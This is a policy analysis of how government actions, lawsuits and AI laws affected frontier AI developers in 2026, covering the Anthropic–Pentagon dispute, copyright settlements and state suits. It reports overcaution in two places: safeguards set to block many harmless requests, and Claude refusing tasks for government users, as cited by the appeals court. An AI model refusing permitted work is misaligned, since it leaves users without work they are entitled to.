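The September accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is public. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them all, according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the accord morally binding, Mascellino reports.

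The commitment sets no waiting period and doesn't require government approval, so it should hardly affect release dates unless an auditor finds a serious fault. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) describes it as a positive step that leaves important questions open. For example, the commitment doesn't name an agency to check whether the companies keep their promises.

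The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force that held its first full meeting in mid-October, might fill that gap. Michael, who defended export controls as a way to keep companies in line, is one of its vice chairs and is responsible for relations with AI developers and for how they report incidents. He also mentioned Justice Department enforcement as another government tool. A developer that expects to lose a model if it reports an incident honestly has a reason to report less, or to sort out the consequences privately first.

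### The election and what could follow

The process changed little in November and early December 2026. No second export order against a model became public, but such letters are private, and a company could keep one quiet if it didn't have to withdraw a product. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported on 2 November that the government had refused to release the framework despite an agreement it reached with Protect Democracy in September. If the government reviewed Google's Gemini 4 models, the review did not prevent Google from launching them in quick succession.

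The larger change was in Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Senator Maggie Hassan, who is due to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks and wants Congress to pass safety legislation quickly. Democrats had already attacked the June order for its secrecy. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House foreign affairs committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters.

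They mostly object to how the government used its power. Conner, for example, wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public reasons and court review. Anthropic has also asked for a legal process that can block unsafe releases. A law like this would make it harder to issue arbitrary orders. It would also make long orders easier to impose, because a developer could no longer argue that the government lacked authority. It would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so it is unlikely to affect releases in early 2027.

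### Delays that nobody announces

The June order did little lasting damage that outsiders can see. Anthropic's revenue rose by nearly half from the second quarter to the third, though it might have risen further without the order. Over several years, the quieter delays could matter more, because they can affect every leading developer and every release.

If review delays every model by the same amount, each release comes later but the time between releases stays the same. Suppose a developer plans a new model every 90 days and each one waits an extra 12 days for approval. The models come out on days 12, 102 and 192 instead of days 0, 90 and 180, so they are still 90 days apart. If the waits were instead 12, 24 and 36 days, the releases would be 102 days apart. Whether reviews are getting longer therefore matters more to a forecaster than whether they exist.

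By that standard the known effects are small, because twelve days is short compared with the American lead over Chinese developers. But a developer that expects trouble can also change its product, which may not cause a delay. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. It also set the safeguards to block many harmless requests. It did both before the order, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it was motivated by fear of officials rather than fear of hackers.

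The order could also have slowed research inside Anthropic, since foreign employees could not use the new models for 14 days. Anthropic has not published how many of its researchers are foreign or how much work they lost. If foreign researchers made up a fifth of the research staff and got a tenth less done, the company lost 14 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.28 days of research. If they made up half the staff and got half as much done, it lost 3.5 days, which is still too little to show in any measure of progress. If the same restriction on foreign employees lasted a year, the company would lose about three months of research at the higher rate, even if all its products stayed on the market.

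The next order might also be narrower. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' nationality. If it can identify foreign users, a ban on them would no longer shut out Americans. The government would face fewer complaints at home and have less reason to lift the ban after three weeks.

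## What the Pentagon's designation cost Anthropic

The June export order ended in less than three weeks. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon became public in February 2026 and is still in court, so it is a better guide to what prolonged government hostility costs a developer. Anthropic is known to have lost only a contract worth at most $200 million and a few commercial deals. But a court blocked the harshest measures after 27 days, and nobody knows what they would have cost if they had lasted.

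### Two refused uses

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

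Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself. He also argued that a promise to obey the law was not enough on surveillance, because AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore mostly arguing about who gets to set the limits.

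On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. This designation is a finding that a supplier threatens national security, and it restricts the supplier's use in government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either a danger or a military necessity. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

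### One order and two designations

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

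The formal paperwork came the following week, which is one reason press accounts give different dates. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws on 3 March, and the company received both notices on 4 March. It sued in two courts on 9 March. It did not receive the full determination under the second law until 19 March, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
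|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Type of risk | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocks the designation | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Anthropic wins | 25 September: government wins, 2–1 |

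The military procurement law covers only contracts related to military information systems. The Supply Chain Security Act could extend the ban to civilian agencies after a review, according to *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under that act while it heard the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

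### Why Anthropic won in California

Judge Rita Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet, and Lin found that it failed to show this.

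The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, who was also negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped relying on this claim, because Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

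Lin also ruled that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the military procurement law, that it should have had notice and a chance to respond, and that nothing showed the Pentagon had considered milder measures. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can still choose another supplier.

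Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sides with the government, thinks Lin gave too little weight to the military's position. He argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military cannot plan properly around an essential supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

### Why it lost in Washington

The appeals court accepted a version of Thayer's argument. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that there had been a dispute over Claude's use in an overseas operation. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system running on Claude might not work when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's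 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had already resolved the cases in which Claude refused tasks.

The majority held that the Supply Chain Security Act covers any supplier that may "manipulate" its product, whatever its motive. It found no retaliation, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's advocacy and excluded the company only when it refused a contract term. It also ruled that Anthropic's chance to respond after the designation was enough, given the need to act quickly.

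Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it appears in a list with sabotage and malicious changes. On the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must accept the defence secretary's demands or risk designation as a national security threat. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that reading could, for example, let the government designate a software company simply because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

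The two courts could both be right about the designations, because the laws are worded differently. But they disagree about why the government acted, and there is some evidence for each view. Hegseth tied his threat to the contract term two days before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the appeals court. But the contract dispute doesn't explain why agencies with no military role had to drop Claude, or why contractors had to end unrelated business with Anthropic. The refusal probably caused the Pentagon's split with Anthropic, and the publicity probably made the punishment much broader.

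On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision has been reported, and the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act remains in force.

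### The losses on record

The direct loss was small, since less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue comes from government contracts. The company took in roughly $185 million a day in the third quarter, about as much as the whole two-year Pentagon agreement was worth. During the dispute, annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) rose from roughly $14 billion in February to roughly $47 billion a few months later, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

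The indirect losses are harder to measure, partly because much of the evidence consists of Anthropic's own predictions:

| Group | What happened | What Anthropic feared |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors and partners | One partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration | Losing 50–100% of revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients |
| Business customers | More than 100 asked what the designation meant for them | Losing "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue, including the contractor losses |
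| Investors | Some raised concerns, but investors put in $65 billion during the dispute | Damage to its reputation |
| Staff | The harms listed in Lin's ruling do not include departures | Damage to its reputation |

The partner in the first row had a contract with Anthropic worth several million dollars a year. Trade associations told the court that other contractors had also ended contracts and frozen partnerships, but gave no total. Lin's ruling is therefore better evidence of actual losses than the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* reports that the company told investors in the prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the president's order and the designation. The company also warned that government actions could harm its reputation with customers, partners,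 employees and investors.

Anthropic's estimate of billions in lost revenue assumed that all the government's measures would take full effect, but the order to civilian agencies and Hegseth's boycott lasted only from 27 February until Lin blocked them on 26 March. Read literally, the boycott also covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud services to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. If they had obeyed, a dispute about contract terms could have stopped Anthropic from training models. But Justice Department lawyers told the California court that contractors could keep using Claude for non-Pentagon work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Google and Microsoft later expanded their computing deals with Anthropic.

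The surviving designation could still cost Anthropic more. Contractors have received requests to certify that they don't use Claude in Pentagon work. National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the certification covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and that some contractors may drop Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Anthropic's third-quarter results can show little of this effect because the quarter ended five days after the appeals court ruled.

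### Who took the work

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. By mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon said it would no longer depend on a single AI provider, so Anthropic is unlikely to get all of this work back even if it wins in court.

Rivals gained experience of military work and a foothold with a large customer, but probably little revenue by industry standards. They also did not get the whole government market. Anthropic announced its Mythos model on 7 April, five weeks after the designation, and the NSA and NASA were starting to use it, according to news reports that month. There is no sign that the designation delayed Mythos or any later model.

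### How much one case can tell

Anthropic's growth doesn't show how much faster it might have grown without the dispute. The company took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If the dispute had cost it $3 billion in sales, that would be about 8% of its potential revenue, and sales would still have risen enormously. When the government cited Anthropic's growth after March, Lin noted that she had already blocked the measures, so the growth was little evidence of the harm they would have done.

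The shortage of computing power may also have hidden or even prevented some losses. Suppose Anthropic can serve 100 customers and 120 want its product. If ten leave because of the designation, Anthropic still sells everything it can supply, because 110 remain. A developer with spare capacity would lose the revenue from all ten. Losing some customers therefore probably cost Anthropic less in 2026 than it would in a year when chips were plentiful.

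Anthropic could also afford to refuse. A developer that earned 40% of its revenue from government agencies and their contractors would probably have signed. The government would then have decided how that developer's models could be used, but there would have been no lost contract, lawsuit or delay to measure. Public disputes therefore tend to involve the companies that can best survive them, and the small losses in this one probably understate the government's power over other developers. In January Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put the any-lawful-use term in every contract for AI services, and in February he told Anthropic that its competitors had never raised the same concerns.

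## Are lawsuits and AI laws large enough to change what developers do?

The Pentagon dispute did Anthropic little harm that outsiders can measure. Private litigation has hurt it more, since it agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. But no lawsuit or American AI safety law is known to have delayed a frontier model. OpenAI has changed how ChatGPT treats teenagers since families began suing, and European privacy law has kept some models out of Europe or delayed their release there. The larger threats come from pending cases. Some could in theory produce damages that no developer could pay, and in others the plaintiffs seek court orders that would stop work regardless of how much money a company had.

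### What damages and injunctions do

A court can order a losing company to pay damages, or it can issue an injunction, which orders the company to do something or stop doing it. An injunction could bar a developer from training on certain data, or require it to delete a model or change a product. A company that can afford damages can pay them and continue as planned, but it can't pay to avoid an injunction unless the other side agrees to settle.

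Suppose a court made Anthropic delete its main model and train a replacement without the disputed data. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $210 million in chips, by the estimate given earlier. In the worked example, training took 100 days and internal testing another 45. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, so it would lose about $26.5 billion in 145 days without sales, over a hundred times the cost of the chips.

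This is close to the worst case. Anthropic could sell an older model in the meantime if the order didn't cover it, and a higher court might suspend the order during an appeal. The company would also lose much less if it had nearly finished a replacement trained on other data.

A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit doesn't automatically get an injunction. The US Supreme Court held in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006) that the plaintiff must also show that it suffered irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction, and that the injunction would not harm the public.

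A claimant who wants an order before trial also has to show irreparable harm. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop Anthropic from training Claude on music publishers' lyrics because the publishers had not shown such harm. They said the training was shrinking the market for licences. Lee said they were asking her to define that market before any court had settled whether developers need a licence, as Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. She also said that damages awarded later could make up for any harm, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies*. Her reasoning suggests that copyright owners who mainly want payment will find it hard to halt training.

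### Eight days' revenue for half a million books

The largest copyright payment so far came from a case that Anthropic partly won. Three authors led by the novelist Andrea Bartz sued the company in 2024 for using their books to train Claude. Anthropic's defence was fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. Copying for a new purpose, which lawyers call transformative use, is more likely to be fair.

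Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on the books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them for an internal library. He ruled that keeping pirated books in that library was not fair use, as Loeb & Loeb's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains. Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books. A trial on damages was due that December, and Anthropic could have owed hundreds of billions of dollars, according to *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

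Anthropic settled instead, and a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The company will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors and publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). It must also destroy the pirated files, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026), but it has kept selling Claude. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

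Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement equals about eight days of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. When Anthropic signed it, the settlement equalled nearly eight months of revenue at the rate of the first half of 2025, when the company took in $1.16 billion. Even then, nothing suggests that the settlement delayed a model. Investors were willing to fund Anthropic's losses, and within a year its revenue had grown enough to make the payment comparatively small.

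The ruling gave developers a reason to change where they get books, but not to stop training on them. If a second-hand book costs $20 to buy and scan, 7 million would cost $140 million, less than a tenth of the settlement. That is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's present size, though it might deter a start-up.

### When damages per work become ruinous

The settlement was affordable because of the price per book and the number of books, and both could be higher in another case. Under the US Copyright Act, owners of registered works can often choose statutory damages, which don't require them to prove how much they lost. These damages range from $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic faced the risk of the higher amount at trial.

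| Works | At $750 each | At $3,000 each | At $150,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 482,000 books in the Bartz settlement | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $72 billion |
| 7 million pirated books | $5.3 billion | $21 billion | $1,050 billion |
| 10.8 million works in the news publishers' case against OpenAI | $8.1 billion | $32 billion | $1,620 billion |

In the news publishers' case, led by The New York Times, damages at the lowest rate would equal 44 days of revenue for a company of Anthropic's size. At the rate Anthropic paid authors, they would equal about six months of revenue. At the highest rate, they would be nearly twice the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in spring 2026. A court is very unlikely to award the maximum for every article, but even a small chance of such an award gives a company a strong reason to settle, which may be why Anthropic did.

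The number of works is also open to dispute. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers want damages for each article. The Copyright Act, however, treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If the court decided that each day's newspaper is a compilation, and each contained 200 articles, the 10.8 million articles would become 54,000 works, and the maximum damages would fall from $1.62 trillion to $8.1 billion. A technical ruling on how to count articles could therefore affect OpenAI more than its engineers' work does.

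Music publishers have separately sued Anthropic for $3 billion over more than 20,000 songs, which is roughly the maximum damages for each song. In November a judge dismissed the suit but let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

A very large damages award could affect a developer's plans long before the last appeal. Defendants who lose usually have to post a bond or other security to stop the winner from collecting during the appeal. A company that had to set aside $30 billion for two years might sign fewer contracts for chips, and lenders would probably charge it more.

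### What the courts have yet to decide

*Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August. Most of the important ones depend on whether training is fair use, and judges disagree about that. Two days after Alsup's ruling for Anthropic, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case but warned that training would "in many circumstances" not be fair use. The law professor Jorge Contreras (2026) attributes Meta's win to poor lawyering on the plaintiffs' side.

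The first appeals court to decide a case on AI training ruled against the AI company. ROSS Intelligence had trained a legal search engine on Westlaw headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law written by Thomson Reuters editors. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court held that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that copying them to build a direct competitor was not fair use.

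The ruling may have little bearing on chatbots. ROSS's product only retrieved existing passages from court opinions, and the court distinguished it from systems that can write new text, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains. But the court counted harm to a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data. Lee had been reluctant to count a similar loss, because developers owe no licence fees if training is fair use. If other appeals courts follow the ROSS ruling on this point, every licensing deal a developer signs could help the next publisher that sues show that unlicensed copying costs it money.

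This matters in the New York Times case because the main developers have already signed many such deals. The publishers also have damaging emails. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products "are largely substitutive, period", according to Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense*. A product that replaces the original is harder to defend as fair use. However, the developers' deals could weaken the case for an injunction, because they give a judge a market price to use in setting damages.

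In September, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide central questions without a jury. OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT logs, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. The publishers counted the articles OpenAI took and put into ChatGPT. Both counts could be right because they measure different things, so the judge has to decide which matters more.

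The Justice Department backed OpenAI in the New York Times' copyright case, writing that the benefits of training on copyrighted material "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026). The same administration took Anthropic's models off the market in June, but by September it was trying to protect AI training. Judges don't have to follow its view, but it makes it harder to convince them that stopping the training would serve the public interest.

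The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Judge Stein agreed, OpenAI might have to pay for licences or show less of each page, but it could keep its models. A ruling against the training itself would be far more serious because it would affect future models too.

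Stein had not ruled by early November, when the last written arguments were due, and Lee was still considering whether training on lyrics is fair use after a hearing on 21 October. Appeals will add more time. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020 and the appeals court ruled in 2026, so a final answer on chatbots may come only after developers have replaced today's models several times. ROSS closed in early 2021, saying it could not afford the litigation, which suggests that copyright suits are much more dangerous to small companies than to leading ones.

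### Suits over harm to users

Most of the suits over harm concern what ChatGPT said to people in distress. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI after he died by suicide following long conversations with the chatbot. Seven more suits over suicides and delusions followed in California that November, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT to end conversations about self-harm and alert a user's emergency contact. OpenAI now faces dozens of private suits.

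Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety on 1 June 2026. It accuses the company of negligence, deceiving parents and selling a defective product, and wants to hold Altman personally liable. The state's attorney general said the company needed to change its programming and might owe "potentially billions of dollars" (Gold, 2026, *Florida sues OpenAI, alleging it's unsafe for children*, CNN). Such totals are possible because state consumer laws often set penalties for each violation. If a court found that OpenAI had misled 200,000 users, a fine of $10,000 for each would total $2 billion.

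Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want penalties, damages and the profits the company made from young users who came to harm. They also want court orders changing how ChatGPT treats children, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

OpenAI replied to Florida that minors "need significant protection" and that it had built this into its products. It offers parental controls, age estimation, and a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and users whose age it can't establish. The suspect in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University had used ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility for the shooting, saying the chatbot gave factual answers available elsewhere and did not encourage the crime. No court has ruled on the states' allegations.

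The parental controls arrived in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. The lawsuit probably hastened them, although regulators and the press were asking for similar protections. The controls show that a suit can change a product well before a verdict, but they probably did little to slow research. In terms of the worked example, this work has a lot of float, because one team can build an age check while another trains the next model.

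The eight states also made one demand that could directly restrict research. They want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models share human values. Researchers have no agreed way to prove this, so a strict order could amount to a ban on work that OpenAI expects to produce much of its future progress. A judge may well think the demand goes too far for a consumer-protection case about ChatGPT's safety claims, and a narrower order about young users looks much more likely.

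*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) points out that each of the eight states sued in its own courts. With Florida, that makes nine sets of judges who could order changes. If each suit had a 10% chance of producing a major order and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The true figure would be lower, because the suits make similar allegations and will probably use much of the same evidence, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. OpenAI could in principle follow an order only in the state that issued it, but running one stricter product nationwide might be simpler.

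### Rivals in court, and the FTC

The lawsuit that most threatened OpenAI came from Elon Musk, one of its founders. He sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a profit-making business. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. The last demand was probably the most dangerous, because OpenAI raises money by offering investors a share in a business, and reversing the restructuring would have thrown those shares into doubt. OpenAI could then have run short of money to pay for chips.

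In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring his claim about the charity and two to bring his claim that OpenAI's leaders had unfairly enriched themselves. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict left open whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when they raised money for OpenAI (SFist, *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case*, 2026).

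OpenAI therefore avoided the remedy without getting a ruling that its conduct was lawful. There is no sign that two years of litigation stopped it from raising money or releasing models, though the lawsuit may have led some investors to ask for better terms.

Musk's company xAI also accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through an engineer who had worked at xAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). Competitors have reason to ask for the remedies that would slow a developer most, but they have had little success against OpenAI so far.

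The Federal Trade Commission has mostly asked AI developers for information. In 2023 it opened an investigation of OpenAI into possible harm to consumers and the company's handling of personal data. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google's parent Alphabet, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. It issued those orders for a study, under a power that lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Answering takes lawyers' and engineers' time but doesn't require a company to change anything.

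An FTC inquiry can still lead to an order to delete a model. In 2021 the agency made Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without proper consent. Deleting a frontier model would be much more drastic. A developer that trained on personal data without permission would have more reason to fear such an order than one that gave a chatbot too few parental controls.

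### What the AI laws require

American AI safety laws mainly make developers write things down and publish some of them. The main duties for the largest developers are:

| Law | Applies from | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use |
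| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, pay for an independent audit every year |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Document each model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data; for the most powerful models, also assess and reduce serious risks, secure the model and report serious incidents |

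California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek, according to The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Anthropic takes in $1 million in about eight minutes, so a hundred such fines would cost it 13 hours of revenue. A leading developer could ignore these laws if fines were the only reason to obey them.

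For a general-purpose model, the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with steady sales, 3% is about eleven days of revenue, some 2,000 times as much as New York's first fine. A fast-growing company would earn that amount in fewer days, because the fine is based on the previous year's revenue. But the largest possible fine would be in the same range as the Bartz settlement, which Anthropic absorbed.

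The laws also differ in which models they cover. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's SB 53, so the law may not require Anthropic to publish a report before releasing them. The EU uses a threshold a tenth as high, 10^25 operations, to presume that a model belongs in its most powerful class. As developers find ways to get better results from less training, thresholds based on operations will miss more of the powerful models.

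SB 53 is unusual in requiring summaries of internal use, since most other rules start to matter when a model reaches customers. California should therefore hear about a dangerous model even if the developer kept it for its own researchers. But the law does not let the state stop the research, so this requirement would slow capability gains only if being watched changed the company's behaviour.

### Can disclosure do more than a fine?

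Supporters reply that these laws shouldn't be judged by their fines. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Companies know the most about their own models, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the basis for those practices. Government bodies can then check what the companies say, and lawmakers can write better rules later.

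The evidence could also help plaintiffs in court. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, but it doesn't let people who suffer harm sue a developer simply for breaking it. They can still sue for negligence or deception under other laws, and a company's published promises may help them win. Florida's complaint against OpenAI, for example, begins with the company's claim that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind" and uses testimony from the Musk trial, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. In the copyright cases, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over tens of millions of chat logs and an executive's journal, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*. Evidence that one plaintiff pays to uncover can become public and help later plaintiffs.

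Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every model for a certain danger, and an incident report later reveals that it skipped the test. If the report raises the chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit by one percentage point, it adds $100 million to the developer's expected losses, a hundred times the $1 million fine. Investors may also sue if the developer told them its safety testing was complete.

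SB 53 holds developers to commitments they write themselves. This gives them a reason to keep their promises but also to promise less, because a vague framework is legally safer than a precise one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

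Audits are meant to fill this gap. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. In September, California passed two laws that set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them. Its governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators inside the leading developers.

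Auditors have a conflict of interest, though, because the companies they examine usually pay them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on both laws, raised this problem in Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An auditor that delays a profitable release may not get next year's contract. A law that let auditors block releases would affect schedules much more than any current fine, and it would make auditors' independence more important.

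So far, SB 53's clearest effect has been on other lawmakers. Ziosi and colleagues credit it with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. They also say that California still needs better evaluation and must ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant to its case for trusting companies first. SB 53 has had no visible effect on release dates, since Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all kept releasing models while it was in force.

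California's AI law could also be short-lived. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that seeks a uniform national AI policy and discourages state regulation. The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, called the order "outrageous", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress could override one.

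### Where law has delayed releases

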